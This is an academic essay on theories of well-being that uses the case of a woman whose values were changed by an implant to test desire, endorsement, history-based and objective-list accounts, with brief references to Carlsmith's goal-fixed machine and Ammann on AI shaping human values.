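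Sobel's own answer is that idealisation does aim at independent facts, but these are facts about what the options are like, not about which is better. He compares it to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers may clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, or believing that there is one she ought to prefer. A desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing, so a desire theorist has a reason to prefer informed desires. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose an ideal agent whose wants are so hard to discover.

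He also rejects the idea that only a person's actual desires are closely enough connected to them. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and do not regard the preferences they would form after hearing the answer as alien. Parents encourage a child to try a new food because the child might like it.

This is a good reason for informing a person's desires, but it doesn't determine which desires to inform. Ada's love of gambling passes Sobel's test, since she knows what a day at the machines is like. Her earlier aversion also passes if she pictured the life accurately. Whoever implanted the device could have truthfully told her that she might like gambling if she tried it. But the child who tries a new food uses tastes she already has, whereas the implant gave Ada her taste for gambling.

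Enoch renewed his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles idealisation can play in such a theory. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Fumagalli cites him among philosophers who ask for coherence in particular. If a person's attitudes conflict, we may need to correct them before we can say what she values at all, and this reason for idealising does not assume any independent truth about her good. But Ada's attitudes are coherent before and after the implant, so making each set more coherent would not make the two agree.

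Desire theorists can also answer Enoch by not idealising desires. Murphy argues that they should, and Heathwood also prefers to count actual desires. Heathwood explains why the cherry pie is bad overall for the man with the allergy without guessing that the man would lose his appetite if he knew about the allergy. He also does not have to say exactly what the idealisation consists of.

### Informing or corrupting

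Anyone who appeals to what an agent would want if better informed has to distinguish informing him from corrupting him. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn him into one too. His idealised self is an egoist if full information includes reading the novel. But if we exclude the novel because it would corrupt him, we have already decided which of his possible values are the real ones.

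He raises the same problem with machines that give people intense bliss. Someone who now cares more about other things might come out believing that time in the machine is the highest good. They may have learned something they were missing, or they may have become addicted. For Ada, the implant could count as a source of information, because only the implant would let her find out at first hand what the gambling life is like. But it would also make her love that life. If we include it in the procedure, she may end up with the gambler's preferences even when we start from her prior values, and if we exclude it, she never gets the full acquaintance that Lewis wanted.

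Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure for idealising an agent. The first is to look for one that is correct whatever the agent thinks of it, but facts alone do not seem to determine how she should resolve conflicts among her values, or in what order she should read and experience things. The second is to use the procedure she actually favours, but she may be undecided between several, and if she did favour one, she could not be wrong to favour it. The third is to use the procedure she would favour once idealised, but we would already need an idealising procedure to find out which one that is.

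It would not help to accept every procedure that the agent would approve of after going through it. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you could also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Ada's implant could easily have made her see the operation as the moment she finally saw things clearly, and her approval would then be another effect of the implant.

The problem is simpler for some artificial agents. Carlsmith describes a machine whose goal of making paperclips is written in one identifiable place. Its designers could give it more knowledge and intelligence while keeping that goal fixed, but they could also read the goal directly, so they would have little need for idealisation to discover it. If someone replaced the goal, extra knowledge would only make the machine better at pursuing the new one. Carlsmith thinks that human values are too tangled to read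 off in this way. On the view he examines, what is valuable for a person is whatever idealising those values produces, so idealisation doesn't reveal an answer that already existed.

He concludes that we can't leave the choice of values entirely to our hypothetical selves. We can consult them, but we have to decide how much authority to give them. That may be good advice for someone working out how to live. It is less useful for judging Ada's case, because she would give authority to different hypothetical selves before and after the implant.

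### Informed preferences without an ideal agent

Fumagalli agrees with the critics that a theory based on complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities is untenable. He defends a more modest theory, which counts the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgment about their options. These preferences may rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. The modest theory doesn't require anyone to experience every possible life, so it avoids much of the trouble with Railton's advisor.

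Fumagalli defends the informed-preference standard against five objections from philosophers and economists. Robert Sugden and others claim that such theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli replies that we can test whether preferences are informed and consistent without assuming anything about the mental process that produced them. Critics also doubt that anyone can work out what these preferences are when people's choices conflict. He answers that researchers can often rely on the choices that are consistent, and can use factual questions or eye-tracking to check whether people understood the options.

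A third objection is that satisfying a person's preferences may not be good for them, even if those preferences are well informed. Fumagalli admits that some cases are disputed, but thinks most of them are hard because the cases themselves are complex, and that other theories face hard cases too. The remaining objections are that economists use "preference" in conflicting ways, and that they should replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or brain measurements. He replies that different conceptions of preference may suit different purposes, and that the proposed replacements have serious problems too.

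His positive argument is that informed and consistent preferences tend to serve people better than uninformed or inconsistent ones. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay for a series of trades that brings her back to the option she started with, but with less money. This is a good reason to help people correct such mistakes, but Ada makes none. Each row of her grid is consistent, and more information would help her pursue either set of values more effectively.

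One of the methods Fumagalli discusses shows how the modest theory might apply to her. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the choice depends on circumstances that should not affect well-being, such as the wording of the question, the comparison is indeterminate unless one of the choices results from a demonstrable mistake about the options.

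Suppose we treat the implant like the wording of a question, as something that can change what Ada chooses without changing which life is better for her. She would choose the unchanged life without the implant and the gambling life with it, and she could make either choice without being mistaken. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, neither life is unambiguously better for her. If we think the implant does affect which life is better for her, we can't treat it this way, and we need to explain why choices she makes under its influence should count for more or less.

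## Endorsement on reflection and how the values arose

A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish she didn't. Most people would doubt that the cigarette does her much good, and they don't need to imagine a better-informed version of her to doubt it, because she rejects the craving herself. If Ada rejected her love of slot machines in the same way, her actual attitudes would give us a reason to discount it.

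### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for something like a drug or a walk, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order desires about which desire should move a person to act. He compared three addicts. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. Another likes his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

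Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction separates two versions of Ada. In the variant where she hates the gambling life, she resembles the unwilling addict. She goes to the machines every morning because of a craving she wishes would stop, so her own attitude gives us reason to discount any satisfaction it brings her. In the original case, the implant also changed what she thinks of her desires. She is glad that she loves gambling and would ask for a repair if the device failed. Asking whether Ada endorses her craving can therefore detect an implant that changed only her first-order desires, but not one that also changed her higher-order attitudes.

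The test can also discount the wrong attitude. Suppose an implant leaves Ada's love for her daughter alone but makes her ashamed of it, so that she wishes she could stop caring. The test would discount the love, which is her own, because of disapproval that the device caused. This can happen without an implant. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, mentions Nomy Arpaly's examples of anorexics and of gay people who repress their sexuality. These people may be better off without the desires they approve of.

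Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If Ada's craving needs her approval before it can count, it is unclear why her approval doesn't need further approval. Frankfurt later answered that a person can identify with a desire wholeheartedly, meaning she has no conflicting attitude at any level and no interest in changing. That stops the regress, but Ada fully meets this condition in the original case.

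### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made endorsement a condition of well-being. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he distinguished a person's interest in getting what she happens to want from her "critical" interest in having what makes a life good, a distinction he also applied to people with dementia. He held that nothing can make her life better in the critical sense if she thinks it has no value, a claim known as the endorsement constraint. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, quotes a similar claim by Will Kymlicka, who concludes that a government defeats its own purpose if it tries to improve people's lives by overriding their beliefs about value.

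The constraint requires more than resonance, because something can appeal to Ada without her thinking it has any value. But it is only a necessary condition for something to benefit her, so while it may imply that cello music now does her no good, it doesn't imply that gambling does.

Thomas Hurka, whose criticism Sládeček discusses, thinks the constraint is absurd if it means that an activity loses all its value when the person doesn't believe in it. Franz Kafka thought poorly of works that others regard as masterpieces, but that didn't make them worthless. It is more plausible that endorsement adds to the value an activity already has. Hurka also holds that endorsing an activity with no value of its own adds nothing. Suppose a day with her daughter is worth 4 to Ada without her endorsement and 8 with it, while a day of gambling is worth 1 without it and 2 with it. A day with her daughter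 that she thinks pointless would then do her twice as much good as a day of gambling that she loves. On this version, Ada's endorsement matters less than the value of what she endorses, which we would have to measure in some other way.

In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Wilkinson (2003) argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds about the value of their lives. Ada's twenty years of motherhood and twenty years of gambling show the problem. If we go by what she endorses at the time, both periods can be good for her, and the constraint gives no grounds for objecting to the implant. If we go by her latest opinion, the implant has removed most of the value of the years before it, since she now sees little value in them. If she must endorse a period throughout her life, neither qualifies, because she dreaded the gambling in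 advance and now sees little value in motherhood. If endorsement at any time is enough, both qualify again.

Dworkin allowed that parents who make a child practise music may improve her life if she later agrees that it was worth it. Sládeček reports that Richard Arneson took this further, arguing that someone may come to value a way of life that others forced on her, when she would otherwise have drifted between goals she never really affirmed. Whoever gave Ada the implant could defend it in the same way.

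Dworkin held that endorsement does not count if hypnosis or brainwashing produced it, because it has to be the person's own doing. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticises the limits he placed on later endorsement as arbitrary. Ada's case shows why he needed some limit. Her endorsement of gambling is sincere, and only the rule about brainwashing prevents it from satisfying his endorsement constraint. That rule concerns how her endorsement arose, so Dworkin's theory already relies on more than what she now approves of.

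### Values instead of desires

Raibley thinks desire theorists go wrong by counting mere urges. On his theory, a person values something if she has a favourable attitude towards it, such as love, desire or enjoyment, and stably identifies with that attitude. Usually this means that the attitude doesn't feel alien to her, that she approves of it without inner conflict, and that she treats it as a reason for what she does. A diner's most intense desire all day may be for the waiter to bring the ketchup. Getting it still does her little good, because nobody takes a desire for ketchup to represent who they are.

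Raibley thinks that doing well means realising one's values and being firmly disposed to keep doing so. He calls this agential flourishing. It requires reasonable health, good spirits and emotions that suit the circumstances, because these keep a person able to pursue what she cares about.

The Ada who regrets her craving does badly on this theory, because she doesn't value gambling and it keeps her from what she does value. But the Ada of the original case values only gambling and succeeds at it every day. Her success is also secure, because the machines will be there tomorrow, whereas an injured hand would have ended her cello playing.

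In a note, Raibley considers a drug that makes a person value her daily injection of it, and he concedes that the injections could then benefit her. He thinks every subjective theory has to accept something similar. Whatever attitude the theory bases well-being on, we can imagine a drug that produces it.

He does doubt that such a life could last. He imagines a willing addict in a concrete bunker, fed through tubes, who only presses a button that stimulates her brain. Without other people or a changing environment, she might lose the ability to think about who she is, and then she could no longer identify with her desire or value anything. Ada could lose that ability too if she played alone in a locked room, but not if she played in a busy hall and talked to the other players between games. In the week after the operation, her identification with the craving may also be too new to count as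 stable, so the same games could do her little good at first and a great deal five years later.

Valerie Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias proposed a related view, that a person is doing well if she is satisfied with her life by the standard of her own values. As Raibley explains, those values must be stable, adequately informed and suited to her emotional nature. Someone who claims to value college teaching but grows steadily more miserable doing it doesn't meet these conditions. In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Tiberius bases well-being on the fulfilment of suitable values over time instead of on the person's own assessment. Either version would exclude a corruption that convinced Ada that gambling was important but left her bored by it. The implant in the original case also made her enthusiastic about gambling, so it can't be excluded on that ground.

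### Sumner's two conditions

If a person's present attitudes cannot reveal that her values are thoroughly corrupted, we could also require that those attitudes arose in an acceptable way. L. W. Sumner moved in this direction in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He held that a person is well off if she has what he called authentic happiness, meaning that she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. These conditions answer the worry that some people say they are content only because others have deceived them or taught them to expect very little.

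Sumner's example of missing information is a woman who has relied for years on the devotion of a faithless partner. She was happy during those years, but when she learns the truth, she may decide that her life was not going well, or that the happiness was what mattered. Sumner leaves this to her, because he thinks a person's own priorities settle how relevant a piece of information is to her well-being.

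Satisfaction is not autonomous if it results from a process that denies the person a chance to reflect critically on the process and its outcome. Ada had no such chance during the surgery, but afterwards she can read about the device and think about it for as long as she likes. According to Wilkinson, Sumner accepts that a person's endorsement can be genuine even if it began with indoctrination. So if Ada reflects on the implant and remains satisfied, her happiness may count as authentic despite its origin.

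Greg Bognar argued in *Authentic Happiness* (2010) that these conditions commit Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism. The information condition shows how serious this is for Ada. She knows that her daughter is lonely but doesn't think it matters to how her own life is going. Before the implant, hardly any fact would have mattered more to her. If her own priorities determine which facts are relevant, we would be using the values that the implant produced to check those same values.

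### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument that it matters how an agent acquired its values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life over many years and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers who secretly install Ann's values in Beth and erase any competing ones. Overnight, Beth becomes Ann's psychological twin. She loves the long hours and, on reflection, endorses her new values as fully as Ann endorses hers.

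Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in living by her values and Beth is not. Since they no longer differ in the structure of their attitudes, he concludes that the difference in autonomy must lie in how they acquired their values. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values, and left her with new ones that she cannot practically give up. His condition requires only that a value not have a history of this kind.

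Frankfurt disagreed. He accepted that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and held that she would be responsible for the actions that came from it. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us and sometimes change us radically. For him, responsibility depends on whether the person now identifies with the desires that move her, as Beth does.

Both philosophers were discussing autonomy and responsibility. Even if Mele is right that Beth is not autonomous, she might still be very well off, since she enjoys her days as much as Ann does. To reach a conclusion about her well-being, we also have to assume that satisfying a value benefits someone only if the value is truly her own. That assumption has some appeal in Beth's case, because every paper she writes gives the dean what he wanted. It would have less appeal if a fever had given Beth the same values,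 because her work would then serve nobody else's purposes.

### Learning how a value arose

John Christman's test depends on how a person reacts to the way she acquired a value. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether she resisted the development of a desire when she attended to that process, or would have resisted if she had attended to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came to have it. Alienation here means rejecting the value, in feeling as well as judgment, as something with no acceptable place in the story of her life.

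This test can detect a corruption that a test of ordinary endorsement would miss. Suppose Ada believes she discovered gambling for herself and has never been happier. If someone showed her the surgeon's notes, she would be horrified and want the device out. She endorses her craving now, but only because she doesn't know where it came from. By Christman's later test, the craving is not autonomous even before she sees the notes.

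The original Ada could see the notes and be grateful to the surgeon. Her love of gambling would still fail Christman's earlier test, because she would have resisted it as it developed. His later test also requires that her reflection not be distorted, so her love of gambling passes unless we can say that something distorts her reflection. But she remembers her old life, reasons well and can discuss the operation calmly. If our only evidence of distortion is that she approves of gambling, we are calling her reflection distorted because we have already rejected her values.

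To reach a firm verdict against the implant, one therefore has to give Ada's earlier resistance the same weight whatever she now thinks of it. Christman's later version no longer does this, because people often resist changes that they are right to welcome afterwards. A teenager whose school makes them join an orchestra may resent every rehearsal for a year and then fall in love with music.

### The same numbers with a different past

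The attitude grid gives a more direct argument for a condition on history. Suppose another woman, Cora, once lived for her daughter and the cello, as Ada did, and gave the same scores of 6 and −8. Over fifteen years, she came to love gambling. She knew where the change was leading, talked it over with people who disliked it, and could have stopped at any point. Cora now scores the unchanged life 1 and the gambling life 9, so her grid is the same as Ada's.

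We can make their higher-order attitudes match too, so that both are equally glad that they love gambling and equally indifferent to losing the cello. If Ada is still worse off than Cora, no theory that uses only these attitudes can explain why. Adding columns or rows, or comparing the diagonal, gives the same result for both women because their numbers are the same.

The argument is only as strong as the belief that Ada and Cora differ in well-being. Some people will say the only difference is that somebody wronged Ada. We can test this by supposing that a stroke, not a surgeon, changed Ada's values, so that nobody wronged her. Anyone who still thinks her life is going worse than Cora's needs the condition on history, while anyone whose judgment changes was probably responding to the wrong.

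Heathwood would reject both versions of the condition, since he thinks an objectionable origin doesn't make a desire defective. And if we look only at how the two women spend their days, it is hard to name anything that Cora has and Ada lacks. If Cora finds meaning in having come to the machines on her own, she has an attitude that Ada doesn't, and the grid should include it.

### Values from childhood

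A history condition that required people to have chosen their values would exclude nearly every value. Children acquire their first concerns from parents and teachers, long before they can assess those concerns. Later values grow out of earlier ones, so a fully chosen history would have to start with a choice by someone who didn't yet value anything.

Mele's negative condition avoids this, because a small child has not yet developed the ability to assess values, so her parents cannot bypass it. Her values are not corrupted in this report's sense either, since she has no earlier values by which to reject them. But suppose her parents bring her up to care only about slot machines. She reaches adulthood with the same values Ada has now and has never had any others. If the difference in their histories determined how well off they are, she should be much better off than Ada. Few people would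 think so, and some would think her worse off, because Ada at least spent twenty years caring about other things.

A defender could require that an upbringing leave the child able to question what she was taught. Sládeček describes compulsory schooling in this way. Schools make children read Shakespeare whether they like it or not, but they also explain why people think he is worth reading. An adult may then see the value of the plays without ever wanting to go to one. Sládeček also discusses girls whose community discourages them from seeking higher education or choosing a profession. He distinguishes those who accept a traditional role knowing the alternatives from those who accept it because their community seriously obstructs the alternatives.

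This gives a workable standard for education, but the standard depends less on how a person acquired a value than on what she can do about it now. Ada meets it despite the implant if she can seriously consider giving up gambling, and Ann fails it despite her admirable history if she could never seriously consider working less.

### Good values from bad causes

The miser whose head injury made him generous is a difficult case for anyone who discounts corrupted values. He would have rejected the injury and its effect, and the injury bypassed his judgment as completely as the implant bypassed Ada's. If these two facts are enough to discount a value, his delight in his friends adds nothing to his well-being. Most people would find this hard to believe of someone who is visibly thriving.

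Hurka's example of justified pressure, as Sládeček retells it, is milder. A philosopher wants to read philosophy but keeps watching television instead, so his wife forces or tricks him into reading. He may well be glad of it later. But he valued reading all along and lacked only willpower. His wife helped him act on values he already had, whereas the head injury replaced the miser's values.

Perhaps the condition lapses with time. The generous man has spent years among his friends, has seen what friendship is like, and has had many chances to reconsider. Wilkinson cites George Sher on a condition of this sort, which requires that a person's endorsement respond to reasons. The man's generosity may now respond to reasons, since he gives because his friends need help and would stop if he learned that his gifts were harming them.

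After ten years, Ada can say something similar. She has seen what gambling is like, and she would change machines if another offered a better game. We would have to say that friendship gives people better reasons than slot machines do in order to deny that her love of gambling responds to reasons in the relevant way. Many people believe that, but it is a claim about the value of friendship and gambling. If that claim explains why we accept the generous man's new values but not Ada's, then how they came to have those values is not part of the explanation.

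### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Poverty or prejudice, rather than a device, has shaped many people's values. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing the change, which relieves the frustration of wanting what he can't have.

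Elster distinguished this from deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what is in his power. He also distinguished it from learning. If someone has tried both town and country and come to prefer the country, moving back to town for a while shouldn't undo what she learned. But the fox would probably think better of the grapes once he could reach them. Elster used cases like the fox's against utilitarians who measure social progress by satisfied wants, because a society could raise its score by making people resigned.

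Ada's love of gambling is not adaptive in this sense. Nothing restricted her options before the operation, and her old life is still open to her. She would decline an evening with her daughter if we offered it, whereas the fox would eat the grapes if offered them. Ada would therefore pass Elster's check for adaptation. Still, both Ada and the fox owe their contentment to a process they did not direct, and both would have been harder to satisfy without it.

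Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discusses women in India who had come to accept serious deprivation. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband and thought of the abuse as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks for less than men earned and did not protest, because she knew of no other arrangement. A theory that counts only satisfied preferences would overstate how well off these women were.

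But Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. People get used to being unable to fly, and a child who gives up hope of becoming a great opera singer may be growing wiser. Nussbaum distinguishes these adjustments from Vasanti's with a list of central human capabilities, such as being healthy and safe from violence. She discounts a preference when it accepts the lack of something on the list. The way the preference formed helps to explain how the person came to accept that lack.

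In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader considers both the content of a preference and its history. She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up under better conditions and after thinking about it. Khader doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman who eats last and least, for example, may be bargaining shrewdly within a family that would punish her for asking for more.

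Ada's craving would meet the first of Khader's conditions if gambling all day is incompatible with basic flourishing. But apart from the implant itself, the craving formed in good circumstances, and no improvement in them would make her give it up. Khader's account fits people who still have some inclination towards a better life that a development worker could help them recognise, and the implant left Ada with no such inclination.

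Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, since it often makes sense to want what one can get. He separates these from the fox's by asking whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This is a reasonable test for someone who has come to love the small town she can't afford to leave. But Ada also endorses her preference on reflection, so it passes too.

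Elizabeth Barnes raises a different difficulty in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say their lives go well and they wouldn't want to be non-disabled. Critics may reply that these people have only adapted to their limitations. Barnes argues that this reply assumes what it needs to show, because we call a preference adaptive in the bad sense only if we already think the person has settled for something worse. The same reasoning would let a prejudiced majority dismiss what gay people say about their happiness.

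Her argument does not show that every contented person is right. Vasanti, for example, later left her husband and was glad she did. But it does show that we can't conclude gambling is bad for Ada just because something unusual made her like it, unless we would also conclude that life in a deaf community is bad for a woman who came to value it after losing her hearing.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

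We can also judge the process that changed someone's values without judging the values it produced. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI is increasingly able to influence how they change. In her sense, a change's legitimacy depends on how it comes about, as a government's may depend on how it came to power.

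Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case falls between these two. A recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed the system to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use.

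By this standard, Cora's change was legitimate and Ada's was not. The miser's change also fails, however good its results, because his wishes could not guide a head injury, just as Ada's did not guide the implant. Ammann accepts that the standard will sometimes forbid changes that seem good from many points of view, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button. She also warns against preventing legitimate change. A system that always served George's present tastes might stop him from discovering new ones.

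This has clear advantages as a rule about how to treat people, because we can apply it before anyone knows what values will result and without ranking jazz against other music. But Ammann sets aside whether the new values are good or bad, and she doesn't claim that an illegitimate change leaves a person worse off. Elsa might enjoy jazz as much as Daniel for the rest of her life. The cult wronged her, but that doesn't settle whether her evenings at concerts do her less good than his do him.

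### What remains after discounting a value

If we discount Ada's love of gambling because of its history, the 9 disappears from her grid. The 1 in the same row also disappears, because the unchanged life gets that point only for the few games it would include, and this leaves the bottom row empty. A real patient would usually keep many of her old concerns, such as her friendships or her sense of humour, and we could score her life by those. Ada wants only to gamble, so without that desire she has no attitudes left by which to score her life.

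We might give the new value a reduced weight instead of ignoring it. At half weight, the gambling life scores 4.5, less than the 6 for the unchanged life. Any weight below two-thirds has the same effect, since two-thirds of 9 is 6. But we can't work out which weight to choose from the history of the value. And since no reduction can make the score negative, we would still need a separate reason to judge the gambling life by her prior values, which score it at −8.

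Ignoring the value altogether also has strange implications for later events. Suppose Beth spends five years after the brainwashing writing a philosophy book, and a fire destroys the only copy. If her love of philosophy has no bearing on her welfare, the loss harms her only by causing distress. Her friends would surely think it harmed her more than that, even if they still missed the old Beth.

One possible solution is to treat the change of values differently from the events that follow it. The implant raised Ada from 6 to 9, and we could refuse to count those 3 points as a benefit because of how she got them. If a power cut then reduced her gambling life from 9 to 7, we could still count that as a loss of 2 points. This matches what most people would think about Beth's book. However, this approach covers only gains and losses after the operation, and we can't use them to work out how well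 off Ada is without knowing her starting level.

We might start from her cheerfulness, her health, or the company of the other players. She doesn't value any of these for their own sake, so we could count them only if they can be good for her regardless of what she values.

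## Measures of well-being that do not depend on the agent's values

Some theories of well-being count cheerfulness, health or company as good for Ada whether or not she values them. These theories are outside measures, meaning that their standard does not come from her values. We can use one without choosing between the rows of her grid, but we still have to choose a measure, and the leading ones differ on what the implant did to her.

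### Pleasure

Hedonists measure well-being by the balance of pleasure over pain. If Ada wakes up eager to play and enjoys every game, they judge that her life is going very well, and probably better than the unchanged life with its worries and hard practice. If she plays without enjoyment, they judge that the gambling does her no good, even if she would choose it over anything else. The 9 in her grid shows how strongly she favours the life, which may differ from how pleasant it is.

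Although pleasure is a state of mind, hedonism does not leave people's good up to them. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, describes a struggling artist who is miserable from poverty and rejection but firmly believes his life goes better than it would if he became an accountant. If accountancy would make him happier, a hedonist has to say that he is wrong. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, makes the same point with an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. For a hedonist, any pleasure he feels is still good for him. The Ada who hates her gambling life could be in a similar position, if she enjoys each game and wishes she didn't.

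Researchers who survey well-being usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ada would answer according to her current values. In another method, people divide the previous day into episodes and score each one. Plant is sympathetic to hedonism and expects this second kind of measure to be more accurate.

The choice also affects Ada's past. Plant imagines someone who was happy and satisfied as a hard-partying student but turns puritanical in old age and decides that those years went badly. If people's own overall judgments determine how well their lives go, his new judgment would lower the value of his youth, just as Ada's latest opinion would lower the value of her years as a mother. Hedonists reject this because a later opinion can't change how much she enjoyed those years.

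Hedonists measure well-being by pleasure because pleasure seems good to most people while they feel it. On this measure, the object of the pleasure doesn't matter, so a surgeon who made Ada equally delighted by a blank wall would have done her just as much good. Anyone who thinks contented Ada's loss is bad for Ada herself, and not only for her daughter, needs a measure that includes more than pleasure.

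### Lists of goods

List theorists usually count pleasure as one good among several. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, mentions loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* has a similar list. Fletcher proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He leaves out knowledge because he suspects that it benefits people only when they achieve something by it or exercise a virtue in seeking it. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

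All these lists show losses in Ada's gambling life, but they also show some goods that remain:

| List | What the gambling life lacks | What it may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| **Finnis** | Friendship with her daughter, music, much of her knowledge | Life, play |
| **Fletcher** | Friendship with her daughter, achievement as a cellist, perhaps virtue | Pleasure, happiness, perhaps self-respect |
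| **Rice** | Her closest relationship, achievement, perhaps autonomy | Pleasure |

We have to weigh Ada's losses against her gains before we can conclude that she is worse off overall. Finnis denied that anyone could measure his basic goods against each other on a common scale. Fletcher makes no claim about the relative importance of the items on his list. A list theorist who gave pleasure enough weight could therefore agree with the hedonist about Ada.

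Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, describes a way to limit this. The value of adding more of one good could depend on how much of it a person already has compared with the others. Suppose the gambling life contains 9 units of pleasure and no other good on the list, while the unchanged life contains 4 units of pleasure and 4 of friendship and achievement together. (These units are separate from the scores in Ada's grid.) Simple addition favours the gambling life, by 9 to 8. If the value of each kind of good grows only with the square root of its amount, the gambling life is worth 3 and the unchanged life 2 + 2 = 4. The gambling life would then need more than 16 units of pleasure to be the better one. Hurka notes that enough of one good can still outweigh the others under such a rule.

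Critics often call lists arbitrary. Fletcher replies that explanations have to stop somewhere in every theory. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, nor can desire theorists say much about why getting what one wants is. He tests a list by imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods, except that one of them also has a close friend. If she seems better off, friendship probably belongs on the list. Ada might see no difference in well-being between two gamblers who differed only in this way. A list theorist can reply that the implant has distorted her judgment about friendship, but he then relies on other people's judgments.

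Lists handle several cases that were difficult for a condition on history. The miser whose injury made him generous has gained friends, so he can be better off even though he never agreed to the change. The girl raised by her parents to care only about slot machines lacks most of the listed goods, although she has never had any other values. Cora, who came to gambling by her own choices, scores the same as Ada on Fletcher's list if their days are the same. She may score higher on Rice's list, because she directed the change in her values and Ada did not. The history of a value matters on Rice's list because autonomy is one of the goods, but it is only one among several, so the miser's friendships can outweigh his loss of autonomy.

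### Capabilities

Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities instead covers what people are able to do and be, whatever they choose. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could eat if she wanted to. At first sight Ada resembles the person who fasts, because her daughter would welcome a visit and her cello still works.

But Nussbaum also counts a person's developed inner abilities, and her list includes being able to love those who love and care for us. Ada can walk to her daughter's house, but she can't love her daughter. On this measure, the implant took away an ability even though it left her external opportunities unchanged.

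Nussbaum bases the list on what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she hopes that people with very different ideas of a good life can accept it for political purposes. She uses it to set a minimum that governments should secure for everyone. If Ada falls below that minimum, she has lost something important, but we can't infer her overall well-being from that, because she could fall below the minimum in one respect and still enjoy most of her days.

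### The kind of creature and the individual

Richard Kraut's *What Is Good and Why* (2007) offers a reason for putting some things on a list and not others. He thinks a living thing's good consists in flourishing, which means developing and exercising the powers that belong to its kind. Human beings flourish when they enjoy using powers such as thinking, feeling, perceiving and living with others. Ada still perceives the lights and sounds of the machines, and may plan her play with some care. But her emotional and social powers have withered, so on Kraut's account she is worse off than she would have been without the implant. The miser is better off on this account because his injury awakened the same powers in him.

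Kraut's standard doesn't come from Ada, so the implant can't change it, however thoroughly it changes her. But it is less clear why the powers of her kind should decide what is good for her. People also have a highly developed power to deceive, which Kraut needs some way to exclude. A woman who loses her hearing loses a human power, yet she may thrive in a deaf community. Kraut can say that she has gained enough in other ways, but he must still count the loss of hearing against her well-being.

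Daniel Haybron's *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) bases the standard of well-being on the individual's own nature. Haybron thinks a central part of well-being is being happy in a way that reflects who one is. By happiness he means a person's whole emotional condition, including whether she is at ease and absorbed in what she does, not just her pleasures. So someone whose temperament suits solitude may be better off alone, even though humans are a social species.

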